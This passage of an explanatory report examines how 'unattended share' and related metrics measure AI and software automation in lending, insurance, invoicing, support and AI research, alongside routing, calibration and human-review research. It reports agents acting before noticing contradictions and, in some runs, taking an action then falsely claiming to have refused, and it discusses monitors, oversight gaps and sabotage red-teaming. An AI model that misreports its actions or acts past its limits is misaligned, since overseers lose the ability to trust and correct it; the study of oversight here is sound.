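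An average over all loans also hides large differences between products. According to PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*, 91% of Upstart's loans were fully automated in the third quarter of 2025. But the company automatically approved less than 1% of home credit lines when it launched that option in June, 10% in September and 20% in October. A home credit line could therefore be very likely to involve a person even when the company-wide share was above 90%. The share also counts a small personal loan and a large home credit line equally.

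The amount of work left to people can also grow while the unattended share stays stable. The number of loans rose by half in a year, from about 373,000 in the second quarter of 2025 to 558,000 in the same quarter of 2026. If Upstart's percentages applied to all of them, the number needing a person would have grown from roughly 30,000 to 50,000, even though the unattended share fell by only one point. These estimates are approximate because the loan totals include Cash Line withdrawals and Upstart rounds its percentages.

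Upstart also reports how its loans perform, so readers can compare automation with results. For each quarter's personal loans, it compares the return it expected when it made them with the return that investors have received or are now likely to receive. Of the 12 quarters from spring 2023 to early 2026, it forecasts that five will miss their targets: the four from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2024, and the fourth quarter of 2024. Loans from the first quarter of 2025 onwards are on course to meet theirs. The company filed the amended report solely to correct this list in one place, where the original had named the fourth quarter of 2025 instead of the fourth quarter of 2024.

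The automated share was 92% in the first half of 2025 and 91% in the first half of 2026, and Upstart says it has increased automation over the years. The weak loans of 2023 therefore probably date from a time when people handled a larger share of the lending. Upstart attributes the improved returns to more conservative underwriting, a steadier economy and better models, so the timing doesn't show that automation improved them. It estimates that economic conditions in June 2026 still raised the risk on a personal loan about 50% above its baseline.

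The return forecasts cover whole quarters of lending, so they do not separate the automated loans from those that an employee worked on. Even separate figures should be read with care, because the loans that needed a person probably went through the same pricing model as the others. If that model misjudged the economy, an employee who checked a borrower's payslip would not have corrected the error.

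### Claims, invoices and customer support

Health insurers have used a similar measure, the "auto-adjudication rate", for decades. It is usually the percentage of claims that software pays or denies without a claims examiner. The software often follows fixed rules instead of using AI.

Payments and denials count equally in that rate, although they have very different consequences for the patient. An insurer could raise its rate by automatically denying claims that an examiner used to investigate. If a doctor's office then spends an hour on an appeal, that work isn't included in the insurer's count. A rate can also leave out claims that the insurer returned for missing information before adjudication began. To interpret the percentage, a patient or regulator would want separate rates for payments and denials, and the number of denials that people later reversed.

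The equivalent for invoices is the "touchless" rate, the share processed without human involvement. Vendors and customers don't all stop counting at the same point. Some follow an invoice until the company pays it, and others stop once the software has matched it to an order or entered it in the accounts. If the invented company stopped counting after the matching and mismatch steps, it would miss the next step, where the two designs differ, and its touchless rate would be 85% under both, since people resolve mismatches on 1,500 of the 10,000 invoices in each.

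Companies may also calculate the rate only for invoices that refer to a purchase order or arrive electronically. These are the easiest to process, so a buyer who receives many paper invoices is unlikely to reach the vendor's rate.

In customer support, vendors may report "containment", the share of conversations that end without reaching a member of staff, or "resolution", the share in which the customer's problem is solved. The two can differ a great deal, because a customer who gets the wrong answer and gives up counts as contained but not resolved. If they ring the next day and reach a person, the company may record one contained conversation and one escalation for a single problem that the software did not solve.

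Resolution is the better measure, but someone has to decide what counts as resolved. The company can ask the customer, wait to see whether they return, or have a language model judge from the conversation. Many customers don't answer surveys, and those who don't return may be satisfied or may have gone to a competitor. ServiceNow's claim that its tool "handles" over 90% of employee IT requests could refer to containment, resolution or something looser. Buyers can't compare a vendor's percentage with others until the vendor says how it defines the measure and how long it waited to see whether customers returned.

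Containment also gives companies a bad incentive, because they can increase it by making the button for a human agent hard to find. The unattended share by case would go up, and the customers who most needed help would lose it.

### Counting the work of AI agents

Agents that work on long and varied tasks do not always have a fixed list of steps to count, so researchers and companies have tried other measures. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which studies agents that organisations already use, counts the steps an agent takes before a person intervenes. The researchers held interviews of 30 to 90 minutes about how the systems work, how the teams evaluate them and what constrains them. They reported the anonymised answers only in aggregate, so the results describe common practice rather than any particular product.

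Counting steps between interventions has the same weakness as the share by step. The system completes about seven steps for each time a person acts in the invented L2 design, and about 36 in the L3 design. But no invoice has more than nine unattended steps, so the higher figure comes mainly from invoices that people never see, not from an agent making longer chains of decisions. Dividing each software step into five would raise the L2 figure to about 35, even though a person would still approve every invoice.

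OpenAI has published a measure based on time, the agent-workday, which is eight hours of work by one agent. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that the company's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in mid-August 2026. A newer Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), says that agent-workdays per researcher per day have risen from 0.5 to 5.7. The August figure is per human workday and the later one is per researcher, so the apparent rise from 3.1 to 5.7 may be partly due to the change in method.

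At 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, agents would account for 76% of the hours, and at 5.7 for 85%. Neither percentage is an unattended share, because the researcher may be directing the agents throughout. Hours also measure effort rather than results, so 16 agents that spend eight hours on a failed approach add 16 workdays to the total. More than a tenth of OpenAI's researchers were running at least that many agents at once by mid-October. The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort* quotes a September statement in which OpenAI said that people still set the priorities and judge the results.

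OpenAI's estimate of how often agents finish a task on their own is closer to an unattended share by case. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeeded without help on 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35% by October. This measure is stricter than the invented invoice count, which includes every payment the system made alone, right or wrong. OpenAI counts a task only if the agent succeeds unaided, so its measure resembles resolution more than containment.

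The rate varies by task. OpenAI estimates it at 79% for monitoring the training of a model, 35% for starting a training run and 25% for writing code for the systems that serve models to users. The company also warns that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved, which could explain part of any trend. If researchers give agents harder tasks, the success rate could fall while the agents get better.

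Anthropic, another AI developer, grades its research work in its R&D Automation Index, using a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of work under close direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share of work led by Anthropic's model Claude rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above.

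A person supervises the work at AL4 by definition, so the 26% is not an unattended share. Anthropic also says that Claude was not fully autonomous in any area it measured. A particular step would count as attended if the supervisor had to approve it, but the level does not record this. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that Anthropic based the index on internal work records such as Slack messages, and the company notes that its own models did the rating. Both choices could distort the index, since a model might overrate another model's contribution, and employees might describe their work differently once using AI becomes normal.

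An outside review offers some support for the cautious reading. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, worked with Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic staff told METR that research advances mainly with AI assistance and not through fully autonomous contributions, although there were signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In informal polls, employees estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgement more than they should.

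The monitoring figures Anthropic published alongside the index give a very different impression from the 26%. In August, about 30,000 agents were at work at any time on its most-used internal platform. Software checks every action before an agent carries it out, and that month it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of these reach a person.

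An action counts as unattended if only software, not a person, has checked it. If people individually approved few of those billion decisions, the unattended share by decision would be close to 100%, even though Claude led 26% of the work that month and did none of it fully autonomously. All three figures could be accurate because they use different units, and a person can direct a project closely without seeing most of its individual actions.

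A fourth unit is the conversation. For its January Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) assessed how much autonomy users gave Claude by having the model answer questions about anonymised transcripts. A conversation may deal with part of a case, a whole case or a file of several hundred invoices, so a percentage of conversations is not a percentage of a company's work. A transcript also can't show whether somebody checked the result afterwards.

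### Tracking oversight as well

All of these measures describe how much work AI does. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the governance institute GovAI, proposes that AI companies also track how oversight changes as automation increases. It defines oversight as understanding a process and exercising informed control over it. The "oversight gap" is the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets.

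The paper distinguishes how much oversight a company achieves from how much it could achieve. A company may have experts and good monitoring tools but not use them, because checking takes time and money. Automation can raise or lower both the oversight achieved and the capacity for it. It can free people to do more checking, produce detailed logs and make fewer errors than people would. It can also produce more output than anyone can review, reduce the number of staff, and leave the remaining staff with too little practical knowledge to recognise a mistake.

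The invented L3 design relieves staff of 9,000 approvals a month. The company could have them investigate suspicious invoices instead, or it could cut their jobs, and its unattended share would be the same either way. By contrast, The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code. A company in that position can hire reviewers, slow down or review less carefully, and only the last would widen the gap without causing delays.

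Chan and colleagues set out 14 metrics, many of which they consider most useful in combination. Some concern the extent of automation, such as the share of research spending that goes on computing. Several others would transfer quite easily to office work, although the paper deals only with AI research:

| Metric in Chan and colleagues | What it records | Possible equivalent in the invented invoice process |
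|---|---|---|
| AI permission lists | Actions AI may take at each level of human approval, including none | The system may approve all but the 1,000 largest invoices |
| Researcher time allocation | How much time people spend on each activity, including oversight | Minutes a clerk spends on each approval |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | How AI takes part in major decisions, and how closely people oversee it | Who decides to pay a new supplier or change bank details |
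| Oversight effectiveness retrospectives | Share of AI outputs with defects, by level of oversight | Errors in invoices that people approved and in those nobody saw |
| Oversight red-teaming | Share of deliberate sabotage attempts that the controls detect | Share of planted false invoices that the controls stop |

The first three are among the easier ones for a company to start with. A permission list, for example, needs only an agreed set of actions and someone to keep it up to date. It would have exposed most of the counting tricks above, since renaming or splitting steps does not change what the system may do alone. It would not show how often the system uses each permission, so the list and the share work best together.

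Defects by level of oversight would be the most informative metric, and Chan and colleagues expect it to take the most effort to measure. A company has to label every output with the amount of checking it received and then find the defects, including those in work that nobody checked. They also recommend that governments set up confidential reporting for some of the more sensitive metrics, possibly as industry-wide totals. That could make companies more willing to report, but a customer or supplier would still not learn how well a particular company's process works.

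The paper is a proposal and does not report trials of the full set. Even with better records, defect rates would be hard to compare between levels of oversight, because companies usually give people the large and difficult cases. Attended work may therefore contain more errors even if the reviewers are good. In the invented L3 design, the company might find more mistakes in the 2,000 invoices that people handled than in the other 8,000, partly because the 2,000 were harder and partly because someone looked at them and could notice the mistakes.

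## How cases are routed to the system or to a person

In the hypothetical L3 design, two rules send 2,000 invoices a month to people. One selects the 1,000 largest invoices, and the other every invoice that does not match its order. Different rules could select a different 2,000 without changing the tier or the unattended share, even if many more wrong payments went through.

A company can route cases by fixed rules, by a confidence threshold, or by letting the agent decide when to ask a person. The triggers for human approval that deVadoss lists require all three methods. Legal, financial and customer impact suit fixed rules, low confidence needs a threshold, and the agent usually has to notice ambiguity.

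| Routing rule | What it takes in | What it decides | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Recorded facts, such as the amount, the type of customer or whether the action is reversible | Cases that meet the condition go to a person | Errors in ordinary-looking cases go through |
| Confidence threshold | A score for how sure the system is | Cases below the threshold go to a person | Errors the system is sure about go through |
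| Agent's own decision | Whatever the agent finds while working on the case | The agent asks or carries on | The agent guesses, asks too often, or asks after it has acted |

### Fixed rules

With a fixed rule, anyone can work out in advance which invoices will go to a person. Software outside the agent can enforce the rule, which applies no matter how confident the system is.

Routing rules depend on what the system has recorded. Suppose a company sends every invoice from a new supplier to a person. If the system confuses a new supplier with an existing one that has a similar name, the invoice won't go to a person, and the system may pay the wrong company. People can also get around a rule based on invoice size if they know it, for instance by splitting a large invoice into several small ones.

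A rule that sends irreversible actions to a person may require little human review or a great deal, depending on the process. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), only 0.8% of the actions that agents took through the company's public interface for developers appeared irreversible. Sending those to a person would interrupt the agents about once every 125 actions. However, almost half of the actions were in software engineering, where people can often restore an earlier version, and Anthropic's own model classified the actions. In the invented process, every invoice ends in a payment, so the same rule would send all 10,000 invoices to a person, which is the L2 design.

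A rule can also work the other way round. In the standard-case system that Koch and Wellbrock propose, the rule defines the cases an agent may complete and sends the rest to a person. This is a safer default because a kind of case nobody anticipated should then go to a person. But the software still has to recognise that a case is unusual. An invoice with a false bank account number looks standard unless the definition requires the number to match the supplier's earlier invoices.

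### Confidence thresholds and selective prediction

Selective prediction is the theory of systems that may decline to answer. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, trace it to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970. In their definition, a selective classifier has two parts: one produces an answer, and the other decides whether to give that answer or reject the case. Two quantities describe how well it works. One is coverage, which is the unattended share by case. The other is selective risk:

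Selective risk = errors among the cases the system decides alone ÷ cases it decides alone

We can apply this to the invented process by ignoring its two fixed rules and assuming that the system would get 200 of the 10,000 invoices wrong if it decided them all. The system also gives each invoice a confidence score, which places it in one of three groups.

| Confidence in the invented process | Invoices | Errors | Error rate |
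|---|---|---|---|
| High | 6,000 | 12 | 0.2% |
| Middle | 2,000 | 20 | 1.0% |
| Low | 2,000 | 168 | 8.4% |
| All | 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% |

If the company sends the low-confidence group to people, 32 errors remain in the 8,000 unattended invoices, a selective risk of 0.4%. If it sends them 2,000 randomly chosen invoices instead, about 160 errors remain and the selective risk is still 2%. The unattended share is 80% in both cases, but random routing leaves five times as many unattended errors.

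A risk-coverage curve shows the selective risk at every level of coverage. For the invented process, the risk is 0.2% at 60% coverage, 0.4% at 80% and 2% at 100%. Random routing would give a flat line at 2%. Raising coverage from 60% to 80% adds 20 unattended errors a month, and raising it from 80% to 100% adds another 168.

*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose a point on the curve. A company can cap the selective risk and maximize coverage, or fix the coverage and minimize the selective risk. With a cap of 0.2%, the invented company could process 60% of its invoices unattended. A company that announces a target of 95% unattended has fixed the coverage, so its error rate depends on how good the system is.

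A cap of zero unattended errors is usually unrealistic. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that in general no method can guarantee both zero errors and any coverage, so a system may have to reject every case to be certain of never being wrong. This holds even when a perfect rule exists and the training examples contain no mistakes. Real invoices are messier, so a manager who demands no unattended errors is in effect asking for the L2 design, and even then the approvers may miss some errors.

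### Calibration

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right. A calibrated system is right on about 99% of the invoices it scores at 99%. If the scores in the invented process were calibrated, their averages for the three groups would be 99.8%, 99% and 91.6%.

A system can rank good answers above bad ones and still be poorly calibrated. Suppose the invented system were overconfident and scored every invoice above 99%, but still ranked them in the same order. Sending the 2,000 lowest-scoring invoices to people would still leave only 32 errors. But if the company let the system decide alone whenever its confidence was above 99%, the system would pay all 10,000 invoices and make 200 errors.

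Confidence scores can also be well calibrated but useless for routing. If a system is right on 98% of invoices and gives every invoice a score of 98%, it is perfectly calibrated. But because the scores are all the same, using them to decide which invoices to send to a person is no better than choosing at random. The risk-coverage curve is therefore better evidence that scores are useful for routing than a vendor's claim that they are "well calibrated".

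Semantic entropy is one way to get a confidence score from a language model. It groups the model's possible answers by meaning and measures how much they vary. If a model gives several different totals for the same invoice, its uncertainty is probably high. But if it misreads a smudged digit the same way every time, its answers will be consistent and its measured uncertainty will be low, even though the total is wrong.

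### Keeping errors under a limit

A company could test a threshold on past invoices and use it if few errors got through. The trouble is that the sample might have been lucky. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a method that allows for this. Applied to invoices, it works as follows:

1. Collect *n* past invoices for which people have established the right answer.
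2. Choose a limit, α, on the share of all invoices that the system may get wrong without a person seeing them.
3. For each possible threshold, count *k*, the errors among the invoices that the system would have decided alone.
4. Use the loosest threshold for which (*k* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 1) is no more than α.

The 1 added to the numerator counts the next invoice as an error. With 4,999 past invoices and a limit of 0.4%, the company can use the loosest threshold that would have let through at most 19 errors. With fewer than 249 past invoices, no threshold would meet that limit, even if the system had made no mistakes. The sample must also include invoices that the system was confident about, so the company can't build it only from the cases that people already handle.

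The method works because a stricter threshold never increases the number of unattended errors. However, it limits these errors as a share of all invoices, whereas selective risk is their share of unattended invoices. A limit of 0.4% of all invoices allows 0.5% of unattended invoices to be wrong if 80% of invoices are unattended, but 4% if only 10% are.

Selective risk is harder to limit because it can rise when the threshold becomes stricter. For example, one of the 12 errors in the invented high-confidence group might be a near-perfect forgery among the 100 highest-scoring invoices. Accepting only those 100 would give a selective risk of 1%, compared with 0.2% for all 6,000. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their basic method can fail badly on measures that both rise and fall as the threshold tightens.

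*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) examines a rule for controlling selective risk. Each correct answer that the system gives alone adds α, the risk limit, to a running total, and each error subtracts 1 − α. With a limit of 0.4%, it takes 249 correct answers to offset one error. The rule picks the loosest threshold that keeps the total above zero on the sample, with a small buffer.

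Wang and colleagues constructed an example in which this rule exceeds its limit, even though the new cases come from the same source as the sample. The rule tries many thresholds, and one may look safe only because of the particular cases in the sample. Their corrected method starts with a stricter threshold, shown on separate data to be safe with some margin. It then loosens that threshold by a limited number of sample cases, so that the margin covers the possible damage. If no starting threshold passes, the system answers nothing.

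They tested the method on three sets of questions for language models. It let the models answer more questions than the starting threshold did, but was very cautious when the margin was small. Even an accurate system can have a small margin if it answers only a few cases. A company that wants a provable limit on selective risk may therefore have to accept a lower unattended share than the sample seems to justify.

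These guarantees also hold only on average over many possible samples and new cases, so a company that sets its threshold once could still exceed its limit by chance.

### When the mix of cases changes

Conformal risk control assumes that past and future cases are exchangeable, which roughly means that shuffling them together would not change the statistics. Invoices from last spring may not meet this condition if the company has since changed suppliers, entered a new country or installed a new version of the model.

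Suppose the invented company sets its threshold so that the system gets 32 of the 8,000 unattended invoices wrong. The company then takes on suppliers whose invoices have an unfamiliar layout, and 1,000 of these invoices replace 1,000 of the earlier unattended ones. The system is just as confident about the new invoices but gets 3% of them wrong. It now makes about 30 errors on the new invoices and 28 on the other 7,000, or 58 in all. Selective risk has almost doubled, from 0.4% to 0.7%, while the unattended share is still 80%.

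If the system had assigned low confidence to invoices with the new layout, it would have escalated more of them. The unattended share would have fallen, and staff would have noticed a longer queue. A falling share can therefore be a sign that routing is working, and the cases may have changed even if the share is steady.

*Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) uses separate data to tune the thresholds at which a language model answers, but claims no formal guarantee if the cases change. Angelopoulos and colleagues extend their method to some kinds of change, but a company first has to notice that its cases have changed.

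Fraud is harder still because people who send false invoices can learn from what gets paid. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) studies a similar setting, where an adversary chooses each new case after seeing how the system handled earlier ones. Strict control of selective risk is not generally possible in this setting. The paper's weaker goal is for the total excess over the limit to grow more slowly than the number of cases. This may be reassuring over several years, but the error rate could still be well above the limit in the first month.

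### Whether agents ask for help

An agent that can ask for help may notice a problem that no rule anticipated, such as a note on an invoice that contradicts the contract. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested how well agents notice such problems and ask for help. They removed three to five pieces of essential information, or made them unclear, in each of 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in querying databases. For example, a task might ask for the number of "quick" pit stops in a race without defining "quick". The agent could ask a simulated colleague, which answered only questions about the missing or unclear information.

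The table shows how often each model succeeded in at least one of three attempts.

| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, had to ask | Coding tasks, full information | Coding tasks, had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

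The test's design explains part of the drop. An agent had to fill every gap to succeed, so one that noticed each of four gaps 60% of the time, independently, would fill all four in only 13% of attempts. The share of gaps the agents asked about is a fairer measure. On database tasks, it ranged from 14% for GPT-5.3-Codex to 61% for Claude Opus 4.6. On coding tasks, no model asked about more than 37%. Many of the questions were irrelevant, so encouraging these agents to ask more could fill a clerk's queue without resolving the problems.

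Most of the gaps became apparent only during the work. When Claude Opus 4.6 could read the description of a database task but not explore the data, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. A company that routes each invoice when it arrives would probably miss such problems, so the agent needs a way to escalate a case partway through.

Trinh and colleagues also trained a smaller model by rewarding relevant questions and penalising irrelevant ones. The model asked better questions and completed more tasks, and training on database tasks also helped it with coding. The weakness may therefore come partly from how developers train models. It does not seem to go away just because models get better at the work itself.

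*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern. It tested 17 models on 263 pairs of simulated office and personal tasks. The agent should act in one version of each task, but a single change in the other meant it should refuse or ask. A pair counted only if the agent got both versions right, so an agent that always acted or always refused would score zero. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right, and the average was 45.7%. On average, the models acted correctly in 80.6% of the tasks where they should act, but held back correctly in only 59.1% of the others.

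The models did worst when two sources of evidence conflicted, getting an average of 28% of pairs correct. An invoice that does not match its order is the same type of problem. This supports the fixed rule in the invented L3 design that sends every mismatch to a person, because the rule does not rely on the agent to stop.

The models were also not noticeably more careful when an action would change something. They held back correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that involved such actions and 61.8% of those that were only requests for information. Some agents acted before noticing the problem. For example, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions were contradictory. In 2.6% of the runs where an agent should have held back, it took the action or delivered the result and then claimed to have refused. A company that counted escalations from the agents' messages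 would record those cases as safely stopped.

AI software generated the tasks, and each model attempted each task only once, so small differences between models mean little. Newer models may do better, but progress has been uneven. Liu and colleagues found that later Claude and Gemini models were better at holding back than earlier ones, while later GPT-5 and DeepSeek models were better at acting but worse at holding back. A company should therefore retest its routing when it upgrades its model.

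Data from real use is more encouraging but harder to interpret. Anthropic found that Claude Code, its coding agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 13% of stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and 11% were to get approval before acting. Anthropic warns that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments, and the data doesn't measure how often it should have asked but didn't.

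### Routing by cost

A confidence threshold treats all errors as equally bad. A company that also considers cost would send a case to a person when the expected saving is greater than the cost of the review:

Chance of error × loss if it happens × chance that the reviewer catches it > cost of review

Suppose a review in the invented process costs £5, a wrong payment loses the full amount, and reviewers catch every error. A £50 invoice with an 8.4% chance of error has an expected loss of £4.20, and a £20,000 invoice with a 0.2% chance has an expected loss of £40, so only the second is worth reviewing. A confidence threshold would do the opposite, sending the first to a person and letting the second go through.

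*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) applies similar reasoning to an agent that can hand its task to a stronger model. The agent keeps updating its estimate of whether it will succeed, and hands the task over when that has the higher expected value. The method depends on those estimates being calibrated, and the paper leaves open whether the signals from current language models are good enough. The step stays unattended after a handover because the task goes to another model, not to a person.

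The next table compares routing rules in the invented process, assuming that errors and confidence are unrelated to invoice size. As before, the 1,000 largest invoices account for 70% of the money, so each is worth on average 21 times as much as a smaller one. The last column gives the total value of the wrong payments, counting an average smaller invoice as 1.

| Invoices sent to a person (invented process) | Unattended share by case | Unattended errors | Errors among the 1,000 largest | Value of the errors |
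|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 at random | 80% | 160 | 16 | 480 |
| The 1,000 largest and 1,000 others at random | 80% | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| The 2,000 with the lowest confidence | 80% | 32 | About 3 | 96 |
| The 1,000 largest and the 2,000 with the lowest confidence | 72% | About 29 | 0 | 29 |

Routing by amount cuts the total value of errors by two-thirds compared with random routing, but lets through just as many errors. A small supplier is as likely to go unpaid as under random routing. Routing by confidence stops most errors but leaves about three in the largest invoices, and those three account for more than two-thirds of the value of the remaining errors.

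Combining the rules is the safest of the four options, but it requires people to look at another 800 invoices, which lowers the unattended share to 72%. A company with a target of 80% would therefore have a reason to reject it.

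## What human review adds to the attended steps

A company that counts only the errors in its unattended invoices is assuming that people catch every mistake in the rest. Reviewers miss some too, and a wrong payment costs the same whether a clerk approved it or nobody saw it. The number of escaped errors therefore has two parts:

Escaped errors = N × [c × e_u + (1 − c) × e_a × (1 − r)]

N is the number of cases, c is the coverage, and e_u is the selective risk, or the error rate among unattended cases. The error rate before review among cases sent to a person is e_a. The catch rate, r, is the proportion of errors in those cases that reviewers find and correct.

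Suppose the invented company has 160 hours of reviewer time a month, about one full-time employee. In the L2 design, reviewers must approve all 10,000 invoices, so they have 58 seconds for each. For the L3 design, assume that they review only the 2,000 invoices with the lowest confidence scores, which contain 168 of the system's 200 errors. They then have 4.8 minutes for each.

| Invented process | L2 design | L3 design |
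|---|---|---|
| Invoices that a person reviews | 10,000 | 2,000 |
| Time for each | 58 seconds | 4.8 minutes |
| Errors put before the reviewer | 200 | 168 |
| Errors in unattended invoices | 0 | 32 |
| Escaped errors if r is 50% in L2 and 90% in L3 | 100 | 49 |
| Escaped errors if r is 90% in both | 20 | 49 |

If reviewers catch half the errors in the L2 design, where they have 58 seconds per invoice, and 90% in the L3 design, where they have 4.8 minutes, the L3 design lets through about half as many errors as the L2 design, even though nobody reviews four in five of its invoices. If reviewers catch 90% in both designs, the L3 design lets through more than twice as many. The tiers and unattended shares are the same in both cases. With a 90% catch rate in the L3 design, the two designs let through the same number of errors when L2 approvers catch about 76%.

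Even perfect reviewers could not bring the hypothetical L3 design below 32 escaped errors, because the invoices containing those errors never reach them. At equal catch rates, the L2 design always lets fewer errors through, so L3 can be safer only if people catch a larger share of errors when they have less to review.

Reviewers may not get more time for each invoice. If the company cuts staff and keeps the pace at 58 seconds an invoice, it needs only 32 hours of review a month. At a 50% catch rate, 116 errors would then escape, compared with 100 under L2. Poor routing would also remove the advantage over L2. If the 2,000 invoices for review were chosen at random, about 164 errors would escape even with a 90% catch rate.

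The formula leaves out mistakes that reviewers introduce, such as "correcting" an amount that was right. If reviewers in the invented process wrongly changed 0.5% of the correct invoices they saw, they would add 49 errors under L2 and 9 under L3. With a 90% catch rate in both designs, the totals would be 69 and 58, so L3 would have slightly fewer errors after all.

### Why reviewers miss errors

The catch rates of 50% and 90% are assumptions, and real rates depend on more than time. One factor is automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without checking it enough. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the research on this bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm, as when a clerk pays a duplicate invoice that the software did not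 flag. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, such as by approving an incorrect payment because the software recommended it.

The review also covers complacency, which in this research means monitoring a system too little. It occurs when several tasks compete for a person's attention, as they usually do for an office worker who approves invoices between other jobs. Both complacency and automation bias occurred in experts as well as beginners. Simple practice did not overcome complacency. Automation bias also affected teams, and neither training nor instructions prevented it.

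Given these findings, a company can't assume that appointing a more senior approver, reminding approvers to check carefully or adding a second signature will raise the catch rate much. However, the review predates today's language models and gives no catch rate for office work, so the company would have to measure its own.

Errors are also harder to find when they are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to find a particular kind of object, such as a tool, in cluttered images. They found that people became much less accurate when the object was seldom there, and warned that the same could happen in searches for knives in luggage or tumours in mammograms.

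The effect was large in a baggage-screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time on only 27% of their appearances, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. The research paper, *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014), reports a logarithmic relationship between frequency and detection, meaning that detection fell by roughly the same amount each time an item became ten times rarer.

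In the invented L2 design, one invoice in 50 contains an error, but approvers have to look for several kinds of error at once, and each kind is rarer. If ten of the 200 errors are false bank account numbers, they appear in 0.1% of the invoices approvers review. In the L3 design, if the routing sent all ten to people, they would appear in 0.5% of the invoices reviewed. Sending reviewers fewer, better-chosen invoices can therefore raise the catch rate both by giving them more time and by showing them errors more often.

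The game's percentages do not apply to invoices, because comparing two account numbers is a different task from searching a picture. There is also some evidence that people can correct such mistakes. In later laboratory studies, people often missed rare targets because they answered too fast, and they caught many of their mistakes when they could change their last answer. A company could try this cheaply by holding approved payments until the evening and letting clerks withdraw approvals before then.

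### A test with 1,053 people

The catch rate was far lower when people supervised a language model. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's coding agent in a test environment. The agent asked for permission before running commands. Partway through each session, the command shown in one request was replaced with a clearly dangerous one, and a research vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Approving the command did no harm because only the text on the screen had changed.

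Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Habit or tiredness could explain that drop, but testers who approved everything quickly may also have been more likely to reach their fiftieth request. If approvers in the invented L2 design caught 13.6% of errors, they would miss 173 of the 200.

Anthropic also ran the commands through "auto mode", in which software checks each action and blocks the ones it judges dangerous. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. Adding the testers' refusals would have stopped six of the 116 dangerous commands that the software let through, about 5%. The testers caught a much higher share of the commands overall.

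Approvers in business processes usually review work last. In the invented L2 design, they see an invoice only after the software has matched it to an order and looked for duplicates. The remaining errors may be the most convincing, so a catch rate measured on obvious mistakes would overstate what the approval step adds.

The experiment has weaknesses as evidence about ordinary work. The testers had no stake in the code, whereas an accounts clerk may know the suppliers and have to answer for a wrong payment. Anthropic designed the software to block such commands and does not report how many harmless ones it would have blocked in the same test. Anthropic also published the result to support making auto mode the default. Even so, 13.6% is low enough that no company should assume an untested approval step works.

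### When the system takes over the decision

The formula treats coverage and the catch rate as independent, but a change in one can affect the other. People who no longer make the routine decisions may get worse at stepping in. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise a 2014 meta-analysis in which Onnasch, Wickens and two others looked for this pattern across 18 studies. Each study compared two or more degrees of automation. A system had a higher degree of automation if it did more of a given kind of work, or if it went beyond gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions.

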